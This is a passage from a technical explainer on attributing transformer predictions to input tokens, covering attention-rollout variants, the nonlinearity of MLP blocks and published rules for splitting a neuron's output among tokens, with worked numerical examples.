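2. Split that vector into the parts that were added to form it, and score each part by its proximity to the sum. The vector after an MLP block has two parts, the residual stream and the undivided MLP output. The vector after an attention block has one part for each head and position read, plus the residual stream.
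3. Keep every part whose share exceeds a threshold, such as 0.04, and discard the rest.
4. Repeat for each vector that the remaining parts came from, down to the embeddings.

The result is a map of heads and positions that a person can inspect. On the Alice-and-Bob task, the map contained most of the heads that earlier researchers had found by patching. It also contained other heads that GPT-2 small uses even on similar prompts without a repeated name. A batch of 50 examples took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search by patching.

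The threshold applies to each step separately, so a route can stay in the graph even if its total strength is very small. Five consecutive edges with shares of 0.05 would all stay, although their product is about 3 in 10 million. MLP blocks also tend to get larger shares than heads, partly because the method divides the attention output into many pieces and leaves the MLP output whole.

| Method | What a layer's numbers measure | How the layers combine | Signed | Depends on the predicted token |
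|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Average attention, half identity | Product | No | No |
| Attention flow | Average attention, half identity | Maximum flow | No | No |
| GlobEnc | Length after both normalisations | Product | No | No |
| ALTI | Proximity to the block's output | Product | No | No |
| ALTI-Logit | ALTI shares and direct logit effects | Sum of each layer's logit effects, shared out by products | Yes | Yes |
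| Information flow routes | Proximity for each head and MLP | Threshold at each step | No | No |

### Measuring the residual share in each layer

The equal mix in rollout is particularly damaging in decoders, because the first position can attend only to itself, so credit that reaches it never leaves. Suppose every later position puts half of its attention on the first token. With the equal mix, each layer moves a quarter of the remaining credit there, and after 32 layers only 0.01% is left for all other tokens. If attention's share of the mix were 10% instead of 50%, about 19% would be left.

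Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, therefore let the share vary by layer. They replace the equal mix with $(1-\lambda_l)I+\lambda_lA^{l}$ and calculate $\lambda_l$ from the lengths of the residual stream $X$ entering the layer, the attention output $Y$ and their sum:

$$\lambda_l=\frac{\lVert X+Y\rVert+\lVert Y\rVert-\lVert X\rVert}{2\,\lVert X+Y\rVert}.$$

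This averages how much length attention adds when it comes first and when it comes second, then divides by the length of the sum. If the stream has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 2 in the same direction, $\lambda_l$ is 0.17. $\lambda_l$ falls to 0.11 if the vector is at right angles to the stream, and to 0 if it points directly against the stream. The rollout also uses no gradients.

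Herasimchyk and colleagues tested ten decoders with 3 to 176 billion parameters on three text collections, mostly with sequences of 256 tokens. For each text, they measured how sensitive the probability of the predicted token was to each input embedding. They averaged these values over the texts and rescaled them to sum to 1 to get a profile of influence by position. They compared this profile with three rollout profiles using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance, as a fraction of sequence length, that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other.

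| Share given to attention | Mean distance to measured influence |
|---|---|
| 100% (no residual path) | 0.62 |
| 50% in every layer | 0.60 |
| Measured for each layer | 0.09 |

For 256 tokens, a distance of 0.60 means moving influence by about 150 positions on average, and 0.09 means moving it by about 23. The measured profiles were often U-shaped, with more influence at the start and end than in the middle. Rollout without the residual path put nearly all the influence on the first token. The measured share gave the smallest distance in all 30 combinations of model and collection.

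Zeroing each embedding and recording the change in the logit gave a similar result, with a distance of 0.10 for the measured share and 0.63 for the equal mix. The two ways of measuring influence differed by 0.06, so much of the remaining gap could come from how influence is measured. With 2,048 tokens, the measured share was still best for every model, though it barely beat the equal mix for two of the 7-billion-parameter models.

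This is good evidence that the fixed half caused much of rollout's bias toward early tokens. But it concerns the average over many texts, which can be right even when every individual explanation is wrong. For example, a method that always splits credit equally between positions 10 and 200 gets the average right over two prompts if only position 10 matters in one and only position 200 matters in the other.

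Half of the models in the study show this limit directly. These models use ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between two positions. Herasimchyk and colleagues set the content-dependent part of their scores to zero, so the rollout gives position 40 the same score whether it holds "France" or "the". For the other five models, they averaged ALTI-style tables over the texts, which also removes the differences between prompts. They say they want to explain systematic position bias, not individual predictions.

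A profile is still useful as a check. If a method's average differs greatly from measured influence, as it does with the equal mix, many of its individual scores must be wrong too, though a close match doesn't show that they are right. A profile can also serve as a baseline for judging whether a token has more influence than is usual for its position.

### Following the single best route

*RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) responds to the same bias by scoring each token on its best route instead of adding up routes. It uses the same tables as rollout, with the equal mix, but treats each entry as the conductance of an electrical wire. A wire's resistance is 1 divided by its conductance, and a route's resistance is the sum over its wires. A token's score is 1 divided by the resistance of its lowest-resistance route to the target position. A shortest-path algorithm finds this route for every token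 in one sweep from the last layer to the first.

In the two-token example, the best route from token 1 stays in position 2 after the first layer and has a resistance of $1/0.375+1/0.75=4$. The best route from token 2 has a lower resistance, $1/0.625+1/0.75\approx2.9$, so RIFT ranks token 2 first. Rollout ranks token 1 first and attention flow gives a tie, although all three methods use the same tables.

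One reason to ignore weaker routes is that early tokens have far more of them. With 28 layers, there are 28 routes from the previous token to the target and about $3\times10^{27}$ from a token 100 positions back. If all wires were equally strong, rollout and flow would both rank tokens from earliest to latest, while RIFT would give every token the same score. In the Qwen3 models, attention flow did rank the tested tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts.

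Unlike the profile study, this one tests rankings within a prompt. Jin and colleagues used three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, each with at most 4 billion parameters, and 576 prompts that they had held out while developing the method. In 448 prompts, the model had to look up a letter in a list of records. The other 128 were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each with a one-word answer in the text. They replaced each of 12 tokens per prompt with a random token of a similar kind, reran the model and recorded the size of the change in the answer's score. They did this twice per token and averaged the results. They finalized the code and the criteria for success before computing these effects.

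Across nine datasets, RIFT's rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.52 to 0.68, which was 0.23 to 0.50 higher than rollout's. The effects of two random replacements of the same token agreed at only 0.59 to 0.71, so no method could have predicted the effect of a single replacement perfectly. RIFT's scores have no sign, so its correlation was unsurprisingly lower, at 0.29 to 0.47, when the direction of the change counted as well as its size.

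Much of the correlation comes from separating relevant words from filler. In the lookup tasks, marking the records needed for the answer would give a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, more than RIFT achieves. Among the other tokens, RIFT's correlation was 0.19 to 0.33. The tasks also suit a method that follows one route, because the model can copy the answer from the prompt. In 94% to 100% of prompts, the best route from the answer's token reached the target position in a single jump. A prediction that combines several facts may depend on many routes, and the study has few prompts of that kind.

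The two 2026 studies are compatible. In the RIFT study, replacement effects had almost no relation to position, because the relevant words could be anywhere in a prompt. The profile study averages out everything except position. Jin and colleagues compared RIFT only with the standard rollout, so we don't yet know whether measuring the residual share in each layer would also improve rollout's ranking of tokens within a single prompt.

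## Why MLP blocks do not split the same way

The table-based methods either skip the MLP blocks or, like information flow routes, keep each block's output in one piece. An MLP block processes each position separately, but by the time it runs, attention has mixed information from several tokens into the vector it receives. To trace the block's output back to those tokens, we have to divide its effect on that mixture among them.

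An MLP block can also change which token matters most at a position. In a 2023 study, Kobayashi and colleagues scored every pair of positions before and after each MLP, using one of the rules covered in the next section. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.79 over the layers of BERT-base and 0.85 over those of GPT-2, so the blocks mostly preserve the ranking but do change it.

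The output of an MLP block splits exactly by neuron, as Jantsch and colleagues note. A neuron is one entry of the block's long middle vector. The block multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's column of the output matrix and adds up the results, just as an attention block adds up the outputs of its heads. But a single neuron's activation is hard to divide among tokens.

### One neuron and two tokens

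A neuron in a plain MLP takes the dot product of its input weights with the normalised vector and passes the result, $z$, through the activation function. If the normalisation scale is frozen, the dot product splits exactly into contributions from different tokens, such as 3 from token A and −2 from token B, which give $z=1$. GPT-2 and BERT use GELU as the activation function, where $\mathrm{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$ and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

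| | Input | GELU output |
|---|---|---|
| Token A alone | 3 | 2.996 |
| Token B alone | −2 | −0.046 |
| Sum of the separate outputs | | 2.950 |
| Both tokens together | 1 | 0.841 |

Applying GELU to each token's contribution separately and adding the results gives 3.5 times the true output. The true output minus this sum is −2.109, an interaction term larger in magnitude than the output. GELU suppresses negative inputs, so token B has almost no effect alone, but when token A is present, token B lowers the input from 3 to 1.

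Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, call the MLP term the "single bottleneck" that prevents a full linear split. Modarressi and colleagues name the activation function as the main obstacle, as does *Why bother with geometry?* (2023).

### Why no separate processing can work

Applying GELU to each part is only one way to process the tokens separately. Suppose we allow any function $g$ for token A's part and any function $h$ for token B's part, and ask only that the results add up to the right output:

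$$f(x+y)=g(x)+h(y)\qquad\text{for all }x\text{ and }y.$$

If $f$ is continuous, this is possible only when $f$ is *affine*, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

To prove this, set $y=0$, which gives $g(x)=f(x)-h(0)$. Setting $x=0$ gives $h(y)=f(y)-g(0)$, and setting both to zero gives $g(0)+h(0)=f(0)$. Substituting these into the equation gives

$$f(x+y)=f(x)+f(y)-f(0).$$

Let $k(x)=f(x)-f(0)$. The equation becomes $k(x+y)=k(x)+k(y)$. Applying this to a sum of $n$ copies of $x$ gives $k(nx)=n\,k(x)$, and so $k(x/n)=k(x)/n$. Also, $k(-x)=-k(x)$ because $k(0)=0$. Together these give $k(q)=q\,k(1)$ for every fraction $q$. Fractions lie arbitrarily close to every number and $k$ is continuous, so $k(x)=x\,k(1)$ for all $x$. Therefore $f(x)=cx+f(0)$ with $c=k(1)$. For vectors, the same argument gives a matrix in place of $c$.

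GELU, ReLU and the other common activation functions are all nonlinear, so none of them can be split this way. The proof applies when each token's share depends only on that token's part. A rule can still make the shares add up if it lets token A's share depend on token B's part, and methods that continue through MLP blocks do this in various ways.

The proof also doesn't show that every whole block is non-affine, because the bends of different neurons can cancel. For example, $\mathrm{GELU}(z)-\mathrm{GELU}(-z)=z$, so two neurons with opposite input weights and opposite output weights form a linear map. Training could in principle produce a block made of such pairs, so we need to measure how close real blocks are to being affine.

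### Cross terms in gated blocks

Gated blocks, which most current models use, have a second obstacle, because each neuron multiplies an activated gate value by a content value. In SwiGLU, the activation function is SiLU, also called Swish, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid of that input. SiLU bends too, so the proof rules out separate processing of the gate. But suppose we had some way to divide the activated gate into $g_1$ from token A and $g_2$ from token B. The product would still be

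$$(g_1+g_2)(u_1+u_2)=g_1u_1+g_2u_2+g_1u_2+g_2u_1 ,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two tokens' parts of the content value. The first two terms each involve one token. The last two are cross terms, in which one token supplies the gate and the other supplies the content.

Let the gate parts be 2 and 1 and the content parts 1 and 4, so the neuron's output is $3\cdot 5=15$.

| | Content from A: 1 | Content from B: 4 |
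|---|---|---|
| Gate from A: 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Gate from B: 1 | 1 | 4 |

The cross terms make up 9 of the 15. If we freeze the gate at 3, token A gets 3 and token B gets 12. If we freeze the content at 5 instead, token A gets 10 and token B gets 5, so which token ranks higher depends on what we freeze. With 1,000 source tokens, each neuron has 1,000 terms that involve only one token and 999,000 cross terms. Bilinear MLPs, which have a gate but no activation function, have the same cross terms.

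*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives an exact formula for a related quantity, the change in a gated neuron's output between two runs. With $g$ and $u$ for the activated gate and the content in one run, and $g'$ and $u'$ in the other,

$$gu-g'u'=(g-g')\,\frac{u+u'}{2}+\frac{g+g'}{2}\,(u-u').$$

On real data, the two sides agreed to a relative error of $7.4\times10^{-8}$. If we measured both changes from the second run instead of using averages, a cross term $(g-g')(u-u')$ would be left over. Using averages splits this term equally between the gate and the content, which is again the equal split of a product. The formula separates gate from content, but it doesn't separate one token from another.

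### Multiplying out the layers

In an attention-only model with frozen patterns, we can multiply out the layers to get one term for each route through them. Elhage and colleagues used this expansion to test how much the longer routes mattered in a small two-layer model. They recorded the model's attention patterns, held them fixed, and ran the model repeatedly. In the first run they replaced every head's output with zero, and in each later run they replaced it with the output that head had computed in the run before. Each later run therefore included routes through one more head. Routes through two heads in sequence had a fairly small effect on the loss, though the test didn't cover the influence of heads on the attention patterns of later heads.

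*The residual expansion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to extend the expansion to transformers with MLPs. For one layer with an attention block $A$ and an MLP block $M$, it amounts to the formula

$$x+A(x)+M(x)+M(A(x)).$$

But the model computes

$$x+A(x)+M\big(x+A(x)\big).$$

A commenter, Joseph Miller, pointed out that the two differ because $M$ is not linear. The author added a note saying that the mathematics was wrong.

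The error can be large. Suppose the stream at a position holds −2, attention adds 3, and the MLP consists only of the GELU neuron, with an output weight of 1. The MLP receives 1 and adds 0.841, so the layer outputs 1.841. The expansion would apply the MLP to −2 and 3 separately and predict $1+2.950=3.950$, more than twice the true value.

According to the discussion under the post, two weaker statements remain true. The stream at any point is the sum of the outputs of all earlier blocks. We can also draw every route from input to output as a separate path, but we can't claim that the output is the sum of the paths. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes an influential earlier version of this idea, in which a residual network is a hidden ensemble of many shallower networks. An objection in the same discussion is that the members of an ensemble should be independent. Here, removing one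 path can change what another path computes, because both enter the same MLP.

*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) approximately recovers the four terms of such a formula. It uses jets, which generalise Taylor expansions, to expand the second block around more than one point, then takes a weighted sum of the results. The resulting paths depend on the chosen points and weights, so the model alone doesn't determine them.

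### Do attention and MLPs really differ?

The proof above also applies to attention, because softmax is not affine. The attention split was exact only with the attention weights frozen, so a fair comparison has to allow freezing in the MLP too.

With the activation function ReLU, this works well. ReLU outputs $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so we can write it as $m\,z$, where the gate $m$ is 1 or 0. If we freeze all the gates of a block at their original values and put them on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, the block becomes

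$$\mathrm{MLP}(z)=W_{\text{out}}\,D\,W_{\text{in}}\,z ,$$

where $z$ is now the block's whole input vector. This is an exact factorisation by the same standard we used for attention. For the neuron with inputs 3 and −2, the gate is 1, and the shares of 3 and −2 add up to the output of 1.

Frozen ReLU gates have one advantage over frozen attention weights, which is that the frozen map stays correct until some neuron's input changes sign. For example, if token A's part rises from 3 to 3.5, the frozen split predicts an output of 1.5, and a new run also gives 1.5. In attention, almost any change to a score changes the weights, as it did in the toy layer.

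Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze the terms that make whole language models nonlinear, which are the softmax weights, the normalisation scales and the activated gates of the MLPs. The models included Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with up to 70 billion parameters. For a given prompt, this produces one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results gives the final output vector. The relative error was about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic, so the error came from rounding. The ordinary matrix of derivatives, computed with nothing frozen, did not reproduce the output.

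So MLP blocks do not prevent a split that adds up for one prompt. But "locally linear" in the title can mislead, because Golden says the matrices reproduce the output only at the exact input used to compute them, not at nearby inputs. The small error confirms that the split is complete, but many splits that contradict each other are also complete. For SwiGLU blocks, Golden freezes the gate and gives all the credit to the content branch. In the gated example, this would give 3 to token A and 12 to token B.

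The architecture makes it easier to choose what to freeze in attention than in MLPs. Each attention weight is a single number computed separately from the value vector, so everything a head moves comes through the values. A researcher can fix the weights in the running model and change only the values, as Elhage and colleagues did in their test of longer routes.

A plain MLP does not separate the multiplier from the content. In $z\,\Phi(z)$, both come from the same number $z$, and no internal connection carries only one of them. We can still freeze $\Phi(z)$, but treating it as a gate is our choice. Each neuron has its own gate, so together the gates can change the direction of the block's output as well as its size.

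Smooth activation functions also offer two different multipliers to freeze. At $z=1$, GELU's output divided by its input is 0.841, while its local slope is 1.083. Multiplying the two tokens' parts, 3 and −2, by the ratio gives shares of 2.524 and −1.683, which add up to the output. Multiplying them by the slope gives 3.250 and −2.167, which add up to 1.083 and leave a constant of −0.242. But the slope is better for predicting small changes. If token A's part rises from 3 to 3.5, the true output is 1.400, while the slope gives 1.383 and the fixed ratio gives 1.262. For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are equal wherever the input isn't zero.

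Oh and Schuler use the local slope and call their decomposition exact because its parts add up once the constants are collected in a bias-like term. Both the slopes and the constants change with the input, so the decomposition is not exact by the stricter standard used here.

SwiGLU has separate matrices for the gate and the content, so a researcher can fix one and change the other, as in attention. But both branches read the same vector at the same position, so a token that contributes to that vector normally affects both. The gate and the content are also both single numbers for each neuron, and only the activation function marks one of them as the gate. This makes it less obvious than in attention that the content branch should get all the credit.

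### How non-linear trained blocks are

These differences would matter less if trained MLP blocks were nearly linear. Mickus and colleagues tested this in 2022 on BERT-base by fitting the best linear map from each block's inputs to its outputs over nearly 900,000 tokens. These maps left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer.

In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) did the same for three small 12-layer decoders. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m have plain blocks with GELU, while llama-160m has SwiGLU blocks. The table gives the share of variance, $R^2$, that the best affine map explained on text not used for fitting. A value of 1 would mean the block was affine on this text.

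| Block | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The values range from 0.22 to 0.996, sometimes with a large jump between neighbouring blocks. GPT-2 and Pythia have the same width, depth and activation function, but GPT-2's second block scores 0.95 and Pythia's scores 0.45. Whipp concludes that linearity results from training, not from the architecture. The pattern was similar on a novel and on a book of mathematical puzzles.

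The $R^2$ values for individual blocks are less certain. For GPT-2's eleventh block, Whipp reports 0.67 in the main survey, 0.74 with about twice as many tokens, and an average of 0.43 in a cross-validation test. He also added a small set of products of input features to the linear map to check whether simple multiplication could explain what the linear map missed. This raised $R^2$ by less than 0.01 in the median block and by 0.13 at most.

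Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, measured the damage to predictions instead, by replacing one MLP block at a time with its best linear map and recording the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. In GPT-2 Large, the rise was between 0.38% and 3.7% for all 36 layers. In GPT-2 Medium, it was between 1.6% and 12.3% for 23 of the 24 layers, but Balogh describes replacing the remaining one, the first, as catastrophic. The range was much wider in Pythia-2.8B, from 1.9% for one middle layer to 513% for the first.

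Balogh concludes that most MLP computation is nearly linear, which seems to conflict with values of 0.2 to 0.4 in the middle of GPT-2 small. The two studies use models of different sizes and measure different things. Replacing a block with a linear map can do little harm to the model's predictions either because the map imitates the block well or because the predictions hardly depend on the block. Balogh didn't compare his replacements with pruning, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

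Whipp's results show that $R^2$ and the change in perplexity can disagree in both directions. Replacing the first block of llama-160m, with an $R^2$ of 0.96, raised perplexity by 76 from a base of about 41. Replacing the first block of GPT-2 small, with a lower $R^2$ of 0.79, raised it by only 2.6 from a base of about 64.

These results also come from replacing one block at a time, whereas a linear account of the whole model would have to replace every MLP. When Balogh replaced 12 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 blocks at once, perplexity rose by 246% before further training. Larger models may be even harder to imitate. In two blocks of TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, Whipp found an $R^2$ of only 0.04 to 0.07, though he treats this as a rough indication. Neither study tested a model with more than 3 billion parameters.

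### From a good average to one prediction

Even a linear fit with a high $R^2$ doesn't split a particular prediction exactly. Suppose the input to our GELU neuron follows a standard normal distribution over many texts. The best-fitting straight line is then $0.282+0.5z$, with an $R^2$ of 0.72. For the prompt with parts 3 and −2, the line assigns 1.5 to token A and −1.0 to token B. Adding the constant gives 0.782, but the true output is 0.841. The missing 0.059 depends on both tokens together, and the line can't divide it between them. If the parts had been 0 and −2, the line would have predicted −0.718 instead of −0.046.

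A fitted line uses the same slope for every prompt, so it factorises exactly under our definition, but it is a different function from the one the model computes. A frozen gate reproduces the model's output for one prompt, but its value changes from prompt to prompt. The proof above shows that a fixed affine map can match the block's output on every prompt only if the block itself is affine.

A linear map can also have a high average $R^2$ but fit badly in the directions that a particular logit depends on. For the third block of GPT-2 small, the $R^2$ is 0.996, but the median $R^2$ of the individual output entries is only 0.16. The average is high because one output direction has most of the variance and the map fits that direction very well.

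Errors are uneven across predictions too. In a middle layer of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh found that replacing the MLP with a linear map raised the median token's loss by 0.003, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 0.3%. At the 95th percentile, the loss rose by 0.45, which lowers that probability by about 36%. The identity of the token at a position was almost useless for predicting these errors. Balogh listed 221 tokens whose loss rose most on average in one set of Wikipedia articles, then looked for them in other Wikipedia text. Of the 149 that appeared often enough to compare, only 47 still met the threshold for the list, and for 40 the linear map gave a lower loss than the original MLP.

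## Splitting an MLP block from a single forward pass

A straight line fitted to many texts misses part of what an MLP block does on any one prompt, so attribution methods compute a new split for each prompt. Three published rules do this using only values from one ordinary forward pass, and they handle most of the block in the same way. They freeze the normalisation scale and pass each token's part of the vector through the input matrix, which splits a neuron's input $z$ into parts $z_k$. They then divide the activation $\phi(z)$ among the tokens, multiply each share by the neuron's column of the output matrix, and sum the results over all neurons.

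The rules differ in how they divide $\phi(z)$:

| Rule | Share of token $k$ | Constant left over |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent (Oh and Schuler) | $\phi'(z)\,z_k$ | $\phi(z)-\phi'(z)\,z$ |
| Ratio (Modarressi and colleagues, in DecompX) | $\dfrac{\phi(z)}{z}\,z_k$ | None |
| Softmax shares (Hong and colleagues, in DePass) | $\dfrac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}\,\phi(z)$ | None |

For the GELU neuron with an input of 3 from token A and −2 from token B, they give the following shares. The last row shows how much the neuron's output falls if we remove one token's part of the input and recompute the output.

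| | Token A | Token B | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent | 3.250 | −2.167 | −0.242 | 0.841 |
| Ratio | 2.524 | −1.683 | 0 | 0.841 |
| Softmax shares | 0.836 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.841 |
| Effect of removal | 0.887 | −2.155 | | −1.268 |

All three rules recover the output of 0.841. But token A's largest share is almost four times its smallest, and token B's share is negative under two rules and slightly positive under the third. The softmax rule comes close to the effect of removing A, and the tangent rule comes close to the effect of removing B, but neither is close for both tokens.

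Which rule comes closest depends on the inputs. If A contributes 3 and B contributes 2, the neuron outputs 5.00. Removing only A lowers the output by 3.05, and removing only B lowers it by 2.00. The tangent and ratio rules assign nearly 3 to A and 2 to B, because GELU is almost a straight line through the origin for large positive inputs. The softmax rule assigns 3.66 to A and 1.34 to B.

### Two straight lines

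The tangent rule uses the line that touches the activation function at the actual input. Oh and Schuler add the line's intercept, −0.242 in the example, to their separate bias vector.

For GELU, the intercept is $-z^2e^{-z^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$. It lies between −0.294 and 0, but it can still be larger in magnitude than the neuron's output. At $z=-2$, the neuron outputs −0.046, which is the sum of −0.216 from the intercept and +0.170 from the tokens. A block has thousands of neurons, so their intercepts can add up to a sizeable vector that isn't attributed to any token.

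If we also freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales, the tangent rule gives the same token contributions as gradient × input, because its slopes are the derivatives of the activation functions.

The ratio rule uses the line from the origin to the point $(z, \phi(z))$ on the curve. This line has no intercept, so the rule divides the whole output among the tokens. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same split for a single neuron, because the average slope between 0 and $z$ is $\phi(z)/z$ whenever $\phi(0)=0$.

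Modarressi and colleagues built DecompX for encoders such as BERT. It carries the token parts through every layer and the classification head, giving each token a positive or negative score for each label. They chose the ratio rule for completeness and efficiency. They say that using a different slope for each token might be more accurate but would need more justification.

Modarressi and colleagues assume that the activation function passes through the origin and is monotonic, meaning that it never falls as its input rises. Under both assumptions, the ratio can't be negative, so a token that raises a neuron's input never gets a negative share. GELU breaks the second assumption, since it falls slightly as its input rises towards −0.75. Modarressi and colleagues ignore this dip because the values there are small. The dip also doesn't reverse any signs, because GELU's ratio is $\Phi(z)$, which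 is always positive.

The tangent's slope is negative below −0.75, where the two rules can disagree on the sign of every share. Suppose A contributes 3 and B contributes −4, so the input is −1 and the output is −0.159. The ratio rule assigns 0.476 to A and −0.635 to B. The tangent rule assigns −0.250 to A and 0.333 to B, with a constant of −0.242. Removing A would raise the output by 0.159 and removing B would raise it by 3.155, so both tokens lower the output. The ratio rule therefore gets the sign wrong for A, and the tangent rule gets it wrong for B.

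All three rules handle strong inhibition poorly. If B contributes −8 instead, the neuron's input is −5 and its output is almost zero. GELU is also nearly flat there, so every rule gives both tokens shares close to zero, even though the neuron would output 2.996 without B. A token can therefore change a prediction considerably by switching neurons off and get almost no credit for it. Measuring this effect requires a second run, or at least evaluating the neuron at a second input.

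### What "exact" means

Oh and Schuler call their decomposition exact for nearly all current transformers, provided the activation function is differentiable almost everywhere. Such a function has a slope at every point except for a set with zero total length, such as the corner of ReLU at 0. At any point where the function has a slope, its tangent line has the same value as the function, so replacing the function with the line leaves the output unchanged. Adding the token parts and the bias vector therefore gives exactly the original logits.

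This is a weak condition. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for any positive input and 0 otherwise. This step function is differentiable almost everywhere, with a slope of zero except at the step. If token A contributes 3 to the input and another token contributes −2, the tangent rule gives both tokens a share of 0 and assigns the whole output of 1 to the constant. The decomposition is exact in Oh and Schuler's sense, but it doesn't show that the neuron would output 0 without token A.

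They use the parts to define a probability with one token's contribution removed. Let $\mathbf s$ be the logits of all vocabulary tokens at the target position, and $\mathbf s_k$ the contributions of source token $k$ to them. The importance of token $k$ for the next token $w$ is

$$\Delta \mathrm{LP}_k=\log_2\big[\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf s)\big]_w-\log_2\big[\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf s-\mathbf s_k)\big]_w .$$

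Suppose only two next tokens are possible, "Paris" with a logit of 3 and "London" with a logit of 1, and "France" contributes 2 to the first logit and 0.5 to the second. The probability of "Paris" is 88%. Subtracting the contributions leaves logits of 1 and 0.5 and a probability of 62%, so the importance of "France" is 0.5 bits. Because importance is a difference in log probabilities, we can add up a token's importance over several predicted tokens.

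The 62% is not what the model would predict if we deleted "France", because the attention weights, normalisation scales and slopes still come from the run that included it. Although the split of the GELU neuron is exact, subtracting token A's tangent share from its output leaves −2.409, which is impossible because GELU never goes below −0.170. The true output without A is −0.046. Subtracting token B's share leaves 3.008, close to the true output without B, which is 2.996.

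Oh and Schuler compared their measure with attention weights and gradient norms in a small decoder, OPT-125M, on two text collections and found weak correlations. They point out that the gradient of a log probability approaches zero as the model becomes certain of the right token, so gradient norms underestimate every token's importance for easy predictions. Subtracting contributions from the logits avoids this problem. Because the correlations were weak, the new measure isn't redundant, but we can't tell from them how closely it matches the effect of deleting a token.

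### Sharing a neuron's output by softmax

DePass keeps the neuron's activation, rather than replacing the activation function with a line, and divides it among the tokens in proportion to the exponentials of their scores. For scores of 3 and −2, the exponentials are 20.09 and 0.14, which give weights of 99.3% and 0.7%. Multiplying these weights by the activation of 0.841 gives 0.836 and 0.006.

Hong and colleagues emphasise that the parts add up exactly to the original residual stream. This is because the softmax weights always sum to 1. But any other weights that sum to 1 would reconstruct the stream equally well, including weights based on the number of letters in each token.

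All softmax weights are positive, so every token's share of a neuron's output has the same sign as that output. Token B therefore gets a small positive share even though it lowered the output from 2.996 to 0.841. Scores can become negative later if the neuron's output vector points away from the predicted token's unembedding vector, but then every token's share of that neuron becomes negative.

The rule also gives credit to tokens that contribute nothing to the neuron's input. These tokens have a score of 0, and the exponential of 0 is 1, more than seven times the exponential of token B's score. In a long prompt, they can together receive more credit than the token that activated the neuron. The next table adds tokens with a score of 0 to the example. Its figures are calculations from the published formula, not results that Hong and colleagues report.

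| Extra tokens with a score of 0 | Token A's share of the output | Share of all extra tokens together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 0% |
| 8 | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| 100 | 16.7% | 83.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 98.0% |

The extra tokens don't change the neuron's input or output. With 1,000 of them, token A would need a score of 6.9 instead of 3 to receive half of the output. With a score of 3, A's share is still about 20 times that of any single extra token, so the ranking within this neuron stays the same. But across thousands of neurons, the small amounts could add up to a background score for every token and hide real differences. In a real model, few tokens contribute exactly 0 to any given neuron, but many probably contribute close to 0.

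For the same reason, an implementation has to exclude later tokens. In a decoder, their parts at an earlier position start as zero vectors and stay zero through attention. But the printed formula sums over all parts, so the first MLP block would assign some of its output to tokens after that position. Hong and colleagues' printed examples list only sources at or before the analysed position, which suggests that their code excludes later tokens.

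The softmax is also sensitive to scale. If all the parts were ten times smaller, giving scores of 0.3 and −0.2, but the output were the same, token A's weight would fall from 99.3% to 62.2%. The ratio rule's shares would not change, because the factor of ten cancels. Scale matters here because the printed formula calculates the scores from the parts before normalisation, while the neuron receives the normalised vector.

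Splitting a word into more tokens changes its score too. Two tokens that each score 1.5 have exponentials that add up to 9.0, but treating them as one part with a score of 3 gives 20.1. Under the tangent and ratio rules, a group's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Hong and colleagues give two examples of prompts scored both by token and by word. In "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", the tokens "Catal" and "onia" scored 6.16 and 1.27, a total of 7.43, while the whole word scored 6.38. In the other, the three tokens of the surname "Darrieux" added up to 6.05, while the whole word scored 4.12.

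The total over the whole prompt hardly changed in either case. Most of the score that the merged words lost went to other words, with "of" rising from 1.36 to 1.59 in the first example and "is" from 0.73 to 1.18 in the second. This fits the formula, since merging tokens leaves fewer parts to share each neuron's output. Hong and colleagues consider both levels useful and think single tokens with high scores may trigger the model's memory of a word. But the scores depend on how a researcher groups the text, so the forward pass alone doesn't determine them.

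They also printed scores for "The capital of France is" with two possible next tokens:

| Source token | Score for "Paris" | Score for "known" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | −0.30 | 0.09 | −0.39 |
| "The" | 1.20 | 1.91 | −0.71 |
| "capital" | 8.94 | 6.00 | 2.94 |
| "of" | 1.02 | 1.41 | −0.39 |
| "France" | 5.06 | 1.80 | 3.26 |
| "is" | 1.20 | 1.41 | −0.21 |

"Capital" has a much higher score than "France" for the logit of "Paris" alone, but "France" comes first for the difference between the logits. Subtracting removes anything a token adds equally to both logits, so it would remove some of the background credit from the softmax. The scores of 1.0 to 1.9 for "The", "of" and "is" may include such credit, but these words could also contribute in their own right.

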